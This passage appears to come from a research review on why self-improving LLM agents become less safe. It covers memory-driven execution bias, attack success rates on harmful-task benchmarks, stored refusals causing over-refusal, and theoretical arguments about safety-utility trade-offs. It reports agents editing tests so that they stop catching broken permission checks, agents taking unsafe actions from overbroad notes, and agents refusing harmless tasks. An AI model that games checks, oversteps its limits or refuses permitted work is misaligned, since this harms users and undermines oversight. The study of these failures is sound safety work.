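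Yin and colleagues present this as an alternative to combining the goals into one reward. They do keep the goals separate when selecting repairs, but their later reinforcement learning stage ranks new attempts by a single weighted score. That score includes a penalty for the attempt's largest weighted shortfall, which makes it harder for excellent security to compensate for a useless answer. *MOAE* (2026) keeps agents that no other agent dominates and applies a preference among them only at deployment, so a bank and a games company could choose different agents from the same search. *MoMHa* (2026) applies multi-objective search to harnesses, with token use as a third score alongside accuracy and safety.

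Training an agent for both goals does not guarantee a better trade-off between them. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents trained in different ways and found a linear trade-off between safety and helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training for both goals at once produced a result along the same line.

The training data included responses from models that scored highly on both goals, so the agents had better behaviour to learn from. That behaviour was also fairly simple, since an agent could usually do well by gathering information with its tools and then offering the user clear options without acting on them. The agents in this study learned from preferences between responses, whereas both SafeEvolve and Yin and colleagues select successful attempts or repairs and train the model to imitate them. That selection may make it easier for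 a model to learn behaviour that serves both goals, but a direct comparison would need to use the same model and tasks for both kinds of training.

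## Why harmless experience makes agents less safe

Screening an agent's memory bank helps only if the lessons in it cause the loss of safety. If longer prompts weaken the effect of the safety instructions, even flawless lessons would do harm, and developers would do better to shorten the prompt or repeat the instructions. Shao and colleagues found that SE-Agent refused far fewer malware requests after storing strategies for fixing bugs, but they could not tell from their experiment which explanation was right. Zhao and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between the two.

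### Seven models before and after learning

Zhao and colleagues tested seven backbone models, all from 2025 or earlier and so well behind the best models of late 2026. In the offline experiments, the agents used Agent Workflow Memory, drawing their routines from WebArena for web tasks and from 269 harmless instructions in a simulated home for household tasks. The researchers then froze the bank of routines and tested the agents on 100 harmful browser tasks from BrowserART, 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives attack success rates before and after learning.

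| Backbone model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% to 50.0% | 56.9% to 63.6% | 21.2% to 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% to 23.0% | 34.6% to 37.7% | 30.1% to 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% to 61.0% | 39.7% to 42.5% | 24.5% to 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% to 53.0% | 45.9% to 51.1% | 25.3% to 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% to 76.0% | 51.8% to 54.2% | 20.1% to 27.9% |
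| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% to 73.0% | 56.2% to 58.1% | 20.4% to 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% to 77.0% | 56.6% to 58.4% | 15.6% to 21.2% |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the rises are small enough to be chance (Claude's on BrowserART was six tasks out of 100), so the main evidence is that all the changes were in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues also report relative increases, which make GPT-4o and Claude look equally affected on BrowserART, at about 35% each, although GPT-4o's rate rose by 13 percentage points and Claude's by six.

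Some of the apparent safety in the household tests is probably incompetence, so those results need to be interpreted differently from the web results. Of the seven models, Qwen3-8B, the smallest, had the highest attack success rate on BrowserART and the lowest in the household tests, while Claude's results were the reverse. Qwen3-8B's household rate was probably low because the model often fails to produce a workable plan, not because it is more careful than the others.

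Agents that used ReasoningBank to keep learning as they worked became less safe by similar amounts. On BrowserART, the success rate of attacks rose from 37% to 51% against GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% against Claude. In a longer run of over 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

Attack success may have risen mostly at the start of the online experiments because the agent retrieves only three experiences at each step, however many it has stored. Its prompt changes most when it goes from no experiences to three, and after that only the choice of experiences changes. If this is right, an agent with a small memory bank is not much safer than one with a large bank.

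### Lessons that only describe how to act

Zhao and colleagues had three annotators read the cases in which an agent behaved safely without retrieved experience but unsafely with it, and assign each case one main cause for the change.

The first cause is "sensitive execution", in which a lesson recommends an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in the current one. An agent asked to turn on a candle and place it in a cabinet retrieved a lesson about activating key components such as lighting, then lit the candle and put it in the cabinet. The second is "standard execution", in which the lesson is a general routine. An agent asked to open a cabinet and break a window retrieved advice to follow a sequence of steps, and it planned the steps for breaking the window. The third and last is "format recovery", in which lessons help the agent produce output in the right form. In Zhao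 and colleagues' example, an agent told to throw an egg could do so once its lessons had given its plan a usable structure.

The two kinds of execution together accounted for at least 83% of the cases on BrowserART for every model, and for 61% to 82% in the household setting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that experience creates an execution bias, because it teaches an agent how to proceed without ever teaching it when to stop. The agent develops this bias because a history of harmless tasks contains no good reason to refuse.

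Format recovery, which accounted for 39% of Claude's household cases, is a different problem. The agent had failed to produce a valid plan but had not refused anything, so the lesson removed an obstacle without making the agent less cautious. Screening lessons for recklessness would not have prevented these cases, because advice on laying out a plan is not reckless. To prevent them, the model itself has to recognize that the instruction is dangerous.

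The percentages also come from few cases. Claude's figures on BrowserART are consistent with a total of 11 cases, so one case changes them by about nine percentage points. The annotators could choose only causes in the retrieved lessons, so their labels could not identify a cause elsewhere in the prompt.

If lessons push an agent towards action, more lessons should push it harder. Zhao and colleagues varied how many lessons the agent retrieved and found this pattern with GPT-4o on web tasks and with Qwen3-14B on household tasks, where agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons were consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three. Developers could therefore make agents somewhat safer by having them retrieve fewer lessons, but this would weaken defences such as A-MemGuard, which needs several memories to compare with one another.

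### Is the length of the prompt to blame?

Retrieving more lessons also makes the prompt longer. To separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o wrote the extra text, which repeated and elaborated on the existing instructions without adding any experience.

| Attack success rate | No experience | With experience | Equally long prompt, no experience |
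|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BrowserART | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, BrowserART | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, BrowserART | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o, SafeAgentBench | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SafeAgentBench | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, SafeAgentBench | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B showed the same pattern. Across the five models and two benchmarks, attack success with the longer prompt stayed within about three points of its starting level and was always lower than with experience. This is the best evidence that something in the experience other than its length raises attack success.

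The control does not show that the lessons themselves are responsible, because the two prompts differ in another way. In the published household prompts, a short introduction before the lessons asks the agent to discuss whether it wants to use each one "and then take action". The lengthened prompt contains no such request. An agent that has just read an instruction to act may be less likely to refuse, whatever the lessons contain. Running the agent with the same introduction and an empty or irrelevant set of lessons would settle whether the lessons are responsible. This comparison is worth making because Cheng and colleagues found that ReasoningBank can shift an agent's trustworthiness score by several points before it has stored anything.

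The control also covers only short additions. Three lessons fill only a few short paragraphs, while a deployed agent may carry a history thousands of times longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that refusal rates shift unpredictably with the length and type of added text, and that agents' performance drops sharply by about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The added text made some models refuse more often, so longer text doesn't make every model more likely to act.

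*Remembering More, Risking More* offers some evidence that newer models become less safe as the amount of harmless material in memory grows. Its tests on coding assistants used 20 requests, each involving a workflow note with a procedure that would expose a password or other credential. The note stayed the same while the amount of unrelated, harmless developer work in memory grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens. Exposures became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform, including those with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The added memories could not have taught the agent the unsafe procedure, because the note already contained it.

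The paper suggests two explanations. Safety instructions may lose influence as other text accumulates, which it calls attention dilution, and routine work with configuration files may make credentials seem ordinary. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no control with equally long text on an unrelated subject. The sample is also small, so a rate of 10% means two requests out of 20.

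Another kind of test gives some support to the dilution explanation. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. Repeating the user's original request and image just before the model's final answer reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. This remedy takes little effort and is worth using, but its modest effect suggests that dilution is only part of the problem.

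*Remembering More, Risking More* also tested office assistants that handled email and scheduling. Shuffling their past interactions mostly preserved the rise in violations, so the content of memory mattered more than its order. Violations rose little when memory was limited to recent interactions, and some of the largest rises came from designs that searched the whole history for related material. These violations were mainly leaks of one person's information to another, so broad retrieval was harmful even without any bias towards action.

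### Broad framing and particular sentences

If the content of the added text makes agents less safe, a developer would want to know whether a few bad passages or the text as a whole is responsible. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, investigated this question for opinions instead of safety. They asked models for their views before and after having them read, do research, debate or face persuasion. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view.

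After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and safety. Reading is closer to harmless experience than debate, where the other side is trying to change the model's answers. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and 23.3% of its tool choices, while GPT-5 changed 13.5% and 10.1%. Stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text, which the text's length alone could not explain.

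Geng and colleagues then removed the sentences most closely related to each question. Even without 200 of these sentences from conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answers in 90% of cases, about as often as with the full text. The researchers conclude that the broad framing of the material matters more than specific information. That goes too far, because Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when given only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text was enough by itself.

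This result is still discouraging for someone screening a memory bank, because it suggests that removing the few most suspicious lessons could leave the effect intact if the others share the same slant. Lessons from harmless tasks do share a slant, since nearly all describe how to get something done. But the result is about political opinions rather than refusals, and no one has yet run the equivalent test on an agent's stored lessons.

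### What the attribution analysis adds

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside three Qwen3 models for evidence that experience drives the unsafe behaviour. A language model's attention heads determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. For each head, the analysis multiplies these attention weights by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's prediction loss responds to a small change in the weights:

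$$I = A^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right|.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Averaging $I$ over the tokens in one part of the prompt gives that part's influence on the output. The retrieved lessons' score stayed high through all layers of Qwen3-32B. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with longer system instructions, the added text's score fell in the deeper layers.

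This shows that the model uses the lessons when it writes its answer, but not that the lessons make the answer unsafe. The formula takes the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign, so a lesson to refuse could score as high as a lesson to act. The prompt also includes a request to discuss each lesson, and the published responses begin with that discussion. The agent will draw on the lessons to write it, even if they have no effect on whether the agent then refuses.

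A direct test of the causal claim would be to change only one lesson and check whether the agent refuses again. The length-matched control is a cruder test of this kind, and it supports the claim better than the attribution scores do.

### Harmless work that makes agents safer

Completing harmless tasks can also make an agent safer, although execution bias seems to imply the opposite. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models up to 20 harmless tasks, followed by one of 400 harmful requests in the same session. Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of harmful requests at the start of a session and 57.8% after 20 tasks, while the safest model, Gemma4-26B, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. Scores on two tests of tool use changed little.

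Sun and colleagues then altered the history and found that the users' requests contributed more than the agent's replies. They suggest that a run of ordinary tasks puts the model in the role of an agent, and that it is more careful in that role.

One detail of their experiment nevertheless fits execution bias. Llama-3.3-70B acted safely on 62% of harmful requests after completing 20 tasks. When Sun and colleagues kept the task requests but replaced the model's work with short agreeable sentences, it acted safely on 86%. Such replacements also discouraged tool use in some models, which could explain the extra safety, but this model's tool-use scores fell by only two or three points. The task requests in Llama-3.3-70B's history therefore seem to make it more cautious, while the record of its own actions reduces that caution.

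The form of the memory probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Sun and colleagues' agents saw the full record of earlier work, in which each action appears beside the request that justified it. Zhao and colleagues' agents saw lessons drawn from that work, without the original requests. *The Memory Trap* compared the two forms directly. Its agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests for correct code. They later faced correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. In 82.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 with its own notes from the earlier sessions altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 0.8% with the full transcripts and 3.2% with no memory.

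The original procedure was to update a test when it is out of date, but the notes often included only "update the test", without the condition. This omission would explain how harmless experience can make an agent less safe even when no single lesson is wrong, and it suggests a more specific remedy than deleting lessons or retrieving fewer. However, transcripts do not always protect an agent. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the same cases from 11.0% to 44.7%.

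### Storing refusals

An agent in use will also receive harmful requests, and it could learn from refusing them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones and let the agent store only refusals, only successful completions, or both from the harmful tasks. They kept these 50 tasks out of the later safety tests.

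Attack success rose when agents stored completions of harmful tasks. Storing refusals kept it down, even when the memory bank also contained completions, but agents that stored refusals completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household setting, agents that stored both fell between those that stored only completions and those that stored only refusals, in both attack success and harmless tasks completed. Zhao and colleagues call this trade-off between safety and utility "fundamental".

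Utility did drop, but the experiment does not show why. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, which they infer from the lower success rate on harmless tasks. Crowding could also explain it, because the prompt has room for only three experiences and each retrieved refusal displaces a lesson that might have helped. Developers could fix crowding by retrieving refusals separately, but that would not fix over-refusal.

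Even if over-refusal is the whole explanation, the result may reflect how the agent stored its refusals. Suppose the shopping agent declines to buy software for secretly monitoring a former partner's phone, and stores the lesson "decline requests for phone-monitoring software". A parent then asks for an app that limits a young child's screen time. The requests are similar enough for the agent to retrieve the lesson, which doesn't distinguish between them. A better lesson would be "decline requests to monitor a phone that belongs to another adult who has not agreed".

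In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard with a memory in which each entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. They measured what these conditions contribute by removing them.

| | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, with conditions | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Agent tasks, without conditions | 19.4% | 20.5% |
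| Chat requests, with conditions | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Chat requests, without conditions | 10.2% | 5.8% |

On agent tasks, the conditions reduced false refusals by about 14 points, but the guard let through 6.5 points more of the harmful requests. A trade-off remained, though a much more favorable one. On chat requests, the guard did better on both measures with the conditions than without them. Choi and colleagues tested a separate guard, so we can't assume that an agent that mixes refusals with lessons about its work would improve in the same way.

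Stating when a lesson applies also matters for ordinary lessons. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores each correction with a statement of when it applies. On tasks that only looked similar to the original, stored corrections made the result worse in 11.8% of uses with the statement and 34.2% without it. On ordinary tasks, the difference was much smaller (4.2% against 6.1%). These figures cover only task results, but applying a stored refusal to a harmless request is the same kind of mistake.

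The effect of stored refusals on harmless tasks also varies a great deal by model. Sun and colleagues placed 20 examples of refused requests in each model's history and then gave it harmless tasks. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing none of them to refusing 14.8%, while Qwen3-30B refused only 0.8%. This variation suggests that making an agent safer does not require a fixed increase in refusals of harmless tasks. But stored refusals can also fail to make a model more cautious. The same examples cut Qwen3-30B's safe rate on AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks, from 63% to 22%.

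Zhao and colleagues have therefore shown the limits of one way of storing refusals, but other methods may avoid them. TAME's trust annotations, for example, attach a caution to a useful lesson instead of adding a refusal that competes with it for space. It is harder to get agents to record when a lesson applies and to respect those conditions. *The Memory Trap* examined 599 notes that agents wrote after users told them to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, and a judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction. Even after reading full transcripts, which preserved the instruction's original scope, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of high-stakes tasks. Agents can also apply lessons in caution too broadly. When users had instead complained about feedback that missed errors, Opus 4.7's notes led it to find flaws in about 60% of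 sound arguments, up from about 1%.

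## Is the conflict unavoidable in principle?

Zhao and colleagues called the trade-off between safety and utility "fundamental", but their experiment covered only one way of storing refusals. Showing that every self-improving agent faces this trade-off would require a general argument. Researchers have offered several general arguments, and their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what an agent learns from.

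### Selecting only for success

Cheng and colleagues begin with a simple model of how existing methods decide what to remember. Let $M_t$ be the memory bank after $t$ tasks, $q$ a task, $s$ the strategy the agent used, and $r$ its task reward. Then

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(q, s) : r > \delta\}.$$

The threshold $\delta$ sets a minimum for task reward, but there is no minimum for trustworthiness. Cheng and colleagues argue that harmless tasks can contain shortcuts that score well but are unsafe, so repeated selection may increase their share of the memory bank. They suggest that, in the extreme case, almost every stored strategy could be such a shortcut, but they do not prove this.

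An invented example shows what the argument needs. Suppose 5% of the strategies an agent tries are unsafe, and that unsafe strategies succeed 90% of the time and safe ones 60%. If the agent keeps only the strategies that succeed, the unsafe share of its memory is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.6} \approx 7.3\%.$$

If new strategies keep coming from the same source, the unsafe share stays at 7.3% however many tasks the agent completes. It rises further only if stored strategies produce new ones. For example, each round might replace the whole bank with copies of its strategies, in proportion to how often they succeed. The ratio of unsafe to safe strategies would then grow by half every round, and about 75% of the bank would be unsafe after ten rounds. Other success rates give very different results.

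| Success rate of unsafe strategies | Success rate of safe strategies | Unsafe share after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 7.3% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 90% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

An agent therefore drifts toward unsafe behavior only if unsafe strategies succeed more often than safe ones, and it drifts far only if it also copies what it has stored. When careful strategies succeed more often, as when a shopping agent checks a cartridge number before ordering ink, the same rule makes the agent safer.

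The unsafe share also grows more slowly under Cheng and colleagues' rule than in the ten-round example, because the rule adds strategies without removing any. If the agent picks a stored strategy at random and stores another copy whenever it succeeds, the bank has to grow tenfold before the unsafe share reaches 14%, and almost 700-fold before it reaches half. ReasoningBank and TAME don't follow the rule strictly, because they also store lessons from failures.

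The argument therefore shows how an agent could become less safe, but not that it must. In their survey, Chen and colleagues likewise describe selection by usefulness as a possible cause of drift, and say explicitly that they are not claiming utility and safety must conflict.

### What a safety constraint costs

Cheng and colleagues write the missing condition as a minimum level of trustworthiness. Adding such a condition can never raise the best attainable task score. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all agents that a learning method could produce, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$ the subset that meets the condition. Then

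$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} U(A) \le \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} U(A),$$

because every agent in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one. This is the sound part of the claim that safety costs performance. It has little to do with safety in particular, since it would apply equally to a rule that memory banks must contain an even number of entries.

The best safe agent can also perform as well as the best possible agent. Fixing bugs doesn't require an agent to write malware, so refusing to write malware need not make it worse at fixing bugs. Even when safety does lower the best achievable performance, this may matter only for agents close to that limit. Suppose the best possible agent would complete 95% of its tasks, the best safe agent would complete 90%, and the current agent completes 60% and often behaves unsafely. The current agent can become safe and complete 30 percentage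 points more of its tasks before the safety constraint limits its performance. Only an agent already on the Pareto frontier has to lower one score, performance or safety, to raise the other.

The inequality also concerns the best possible agent, which a limited search may never find. A safety requirement could steer the search away from shortcuts that work only on the practice tasks and toward a better agent. EvoSafeHarness, for example, raised utility on AgentDojo while cutting attack success to zero.

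Some conflicts are unavoidable given what the agent knows. If a parent and an abusive former partner send identical messages asking for phone-monitoring software, an agent that sees only the message has to treat them alike, so it either fails the parent or helps the abuser. It could ask whose phone it is, but that takes time and the abuser may lie. An agent that never learns faces the same problem, and learning could reduce it by teaching the agent which questions help distinguish the two.

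Task performance and trustworthiness also conflict if the measure of success rewards harm, as with the customer service agent that earned high ratings for giving unjustified refunds. Developers can remove this conflict by changing the measure.

### Self-improvement in isolation

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving, remain isolated from human input and stay safe all at once. Some of its examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

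They model the agents at round $t$ as a probability distribution $P_t$ over all possible texts. An ideal distribution $\pi^*$ gives nearly all its probability to safe texts. They measure safety by how far the agents are from this ideal, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when the agents rarely produce texts that the ideal would produce. In each round, the agents generate $N$ texts, optionally filter them by their own criteria, and train on the results. Isolation means that they receive no new information about $\pi^*$ after the start.

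Their argument is about rare safe responses. If a kind of safe response has probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from a round's $N$ training texts is $(1-p)^N$. With $N = 1{,}000$, a response that makes up 1% of the agents' output is almost never missing, but one that makes up 0.1% is missing from 37% of rounds. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour becomes less likely, on average, whenever the training texts contain neither it nor anything similar. Under this assumption, rare safe responses fade, and the agents either produce more unsafe text or repeat a narrower range of safe text.

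This fits misevolution well, since an agent that trains on its own harmless work has few refusals in its training data. But the proof does not show that safety must decline. It assumes that behaviour missing from the data fades, and it concludes only that isolated agents "typically" become less safe once training has made parts of their safe behaviour rare.

Wang and colleagues support the stronger claim with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Applied to isolated agents, it implies that their information about $\pi^*$ can never increase:

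$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the state of all the agents at round $t$. However, the information can stay the same. If the group keeps a frozen copy of one original agent, it never loses the information that this agent began with, and it could use the copy to judge new training texts. Nothing from outside enters, so the group remains isolated. The group might even become safer, because a model can know that a response is harmful and still give it, and training on its own criticism could bring its behaviour closer to what it knows.

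Under this divergence, a loss of variety also counts as a loss of safety. An agent that answers every harmful request with the same polite refusal would be far from an ideal distribution of many different refusals, but it would not be dangerous.

Wang and colleagues ran two self-improving systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One used reinforcement learning, with one model writing questions and another solving them. The other stored summaries of conversations between agents in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions. Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses to the attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory-based system lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

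These results are consistent with the theory but do not test its central claim, because Wang and colleagues did not compare the agents with the same systems receiving outside feedback. They also do not report whether the agents got better at any task. The Moltbook examples are weaker evidence. They include an invented religion that other agents joined and a thread on destroying human civilization, but a few chosen threads cannot show that agents became less safe over time.

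Few deployed agents are cut off from people, but an agent can have plenty of contact with the world and still lack information about safety. A shopping agent that is told only whether each order went through is nearly isolated from such information. Its weights are fixed, though, so it keeps its original safety training. Agents that retrain themselves on task success lack this protection, so Wang and colleagues' argument applies best to them.

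Wang and colleagues propose several remedies but test none. An outside verifier, such as a set of rules or a human reviewer, could remove unsafe data before training. Developers could also add real-world data, or regularly compare the agents with the original model and restore an earlier version if the agents have drifted too far. Two other remedies, sampling more randomly and deleting old memories, use no outside information. If either kept the agents safe, isolated agents would not inevitably decline.

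### Self-modification and the ability to keep learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, study a different kind of loss, in which an agent that rewrites itself to perform better now may lose the ability to learn reliably later. They consider changes to the agent's learning algorithm, the set of prediction rules it can represent, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the procedure by which it approves changes. The agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility.

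The result uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "call every number above this cut-off positive" can label any single number either way, but they cannot call the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so their VC dimension is 1. A very flexible family can fit any data, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

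Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent remains guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the data source, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Their revised paper emphasizes that limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately is not enough. For example, an agent that can represent only one rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero at every moment, but the set of rules it moves through could have an infinite one.

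They also show how an agent could destroy this guarantee through changes that each look worthwhile. To show this, they assume that there is always a more flexible version that fits the current data at least as well, and that the agent's utility includes a bonus for flexibility. The second assumption is strong, since few developers would reward flexibility for its own sake.

The proposed safeguard, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if the new version stays within a fixed limit $K$ on flexibility and does sufficiently better on separate validation data. If $\hat R$ is the measured error rate, the second condition is

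$$\hat R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Each measured error rate may differ from the true one by up to $\varepsilon$, so the margin of $2\varepsilon$ covers the worst case, in which the old version looks worse than it is and the new one looks better than it is. Every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$, with high probability. If the error rate starts at 30%, cannot go below 10%, and must fall by at least two percentage points with each accepted change, the agent can make at most ten changes.

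The safeguard can be very demanding. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $n$ validation examples. With $K = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, so a change would have to reduce measured error by more than 20 percentage points. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would take about a million examples.

In a simulation, an agent that kept adding flexibility finished with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that used Two-Gate. The simulation did not involve language-model agents.

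Self-improving language agents fit the theory only loosely. The main theorems assume that every example comes independently from the same unchanging source, whereas an agent's own actions affect which situations it meets next. An unlimited memory bank could in principle hold an answer to every past question, which would make the VC dimension infinite. Any fixed limit on storage makes it finite, but the guarantee may still require too many examples to be useful. For example, a bank of 1,000 entries with 100 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, gives an upper bound of about 1.7 million on the VC dimension, and the agent might need many times that number of examples. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern deep learning often does far better than such worst-case theory predicts.

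More importantly, the theorem is about how well an agent generalizes, not harm. An agent could learn to fulfill malware requests and generalize that behaviour perfectly. Like Tang and colleagues' gate, Two-Gate would miss this if the validation data contained only bug fixes.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) connects the theorem to safety by treating human feedback, written principles and guardrails as lessons that the agent has to generalize. A very flexible agent corrected for one unjustified refund might learn to avoid only that exact refund. This risk is plausible for agents that can rewrite themselves extensively, but the theorem shows only that the guarantee no longer covers such corrections, which might still work.

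### When training on success leaves safety unchanged

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can avoid the conflict. In this form of training, a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the model from moving far from its starting version.

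Cho and colleagues treat each answer as following one of a finite number of paths. Path $r$ has a fixed probability $g(r)$ of success and a fixed probability $s(r)$ of being safe. They prove that the best model under this objective multiplies the original probability of each path by

$$w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The change in average safety is therefore

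$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if safer paths tend to succeed more often, negative if they tend to succeed less often, and zero if safety and success are independent. In the last case, training leaves average safety unchanged.

Selection from a memory bank follows the same formula, with each strategy's success rate as $w$. In the earlier example, the unsafe share rose because unsafe strategies succeeded more often. The outcome in both arguments therefore depends on whether unsafe strategies have the higher $w$, although one argument is meant as a warning about drift and the other as reassurance.

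If safety and success are not independent, Cho and colleagues can still put an upper limit on the change in the probability of a safe answer, but the limit can be too loose to help. Suppose again that 5% of answers are unsafe and that success rates are 90% for unsafe answers and 60% for safe ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model gives unsafe answers 51% of the time. Their worst-case formula limits the change to 2.13, but no probability can change by more than 1.

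The theory also works out the best response to each prompt separately. Mathematics training doesn't reward any response to a harmful request, so in theory the model's responses to such requests stay the same. In practice, a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change how it responds to a request for malware. The theory therefore leaves out the main way harmless training could make a model less safe.

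Cho and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models, using five sets of harmful prompts and a classifier that judged whether each response was harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. When we pool the 1,418 prompts in the five sets, the results differ greatly between models. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and a dash marks models without a clear score on it.

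| Starting model and training | Harmful responses | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, verifiable rewards (mathematics) | 26.0% to 28.6% | 64.6% to 78.2% |
| 7B-Instruct, verifiable rewards (mathematics) | 14.5% to 16.9% | 77.2% to 76.2% |
| 7B-Instruct, verifiable rewards (code) | 14.5% to 15.2% | – |
| 32B-Instruct, verifiable rewards (mathematics) | 9.8% to 13.8% | 81.6% to 82.2% |
| Math-7B, verifiable rewards (GRPO) | 59.8% to 51.1% | 63.6% to 80.2% |
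| Math-7B, verifiable rewards (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% to 39.4% | – |
| 32B-Instruct, fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% to 25.0% | 81.6% to 93.2% |
| 32B-Instruct, fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% to 44.1% | 81.6% to 91.6% |

Only the two models that started from Math-7B became safer, and Math-7B initially gave harmful responses to most of the prompts. The other four became slightly less safe. The 32B model's four-point rise in harmful responses is too large to attribute to chance.

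The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the model learned. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 32B model's mathematical ability, while fine-tuning raised it substantially. A model that learns little has less opportunity to become unsafe. A fairer test would compare the two methods after equal gains in accuracy.

Even so, the first Math-7B model improved on both measures from its own starting point, so learning from task success does not always reduce safety. The covariance formula allows for both this result and the loss of safety that Shao and colleagues found in the Absolute-Zero models, even though the two appear to conflict. Like Cho and colleagues, Shao and colleagues found that fine-tuning did more damage than reinforcement learning.

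The penalty for moving away from the starting model is unlikely to explain why safety changed so little in these experiments. Cho and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.001 for the 32B model and 0.0001 for the 7B models. At these values, the theoretically optimal model would almost always choose whichever path succeeds most often, however unsafe. The models probably stayed closer to their starting points because training stopped long before they reached that optimum.

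Some deployed agents, such as coding agents that can run tests, have rewards that a program can verify. But task performance and trustworthiness are less likely to be independent for agents that act in the world, because skipping a confirmation or a security check can make success quicker and more likely.

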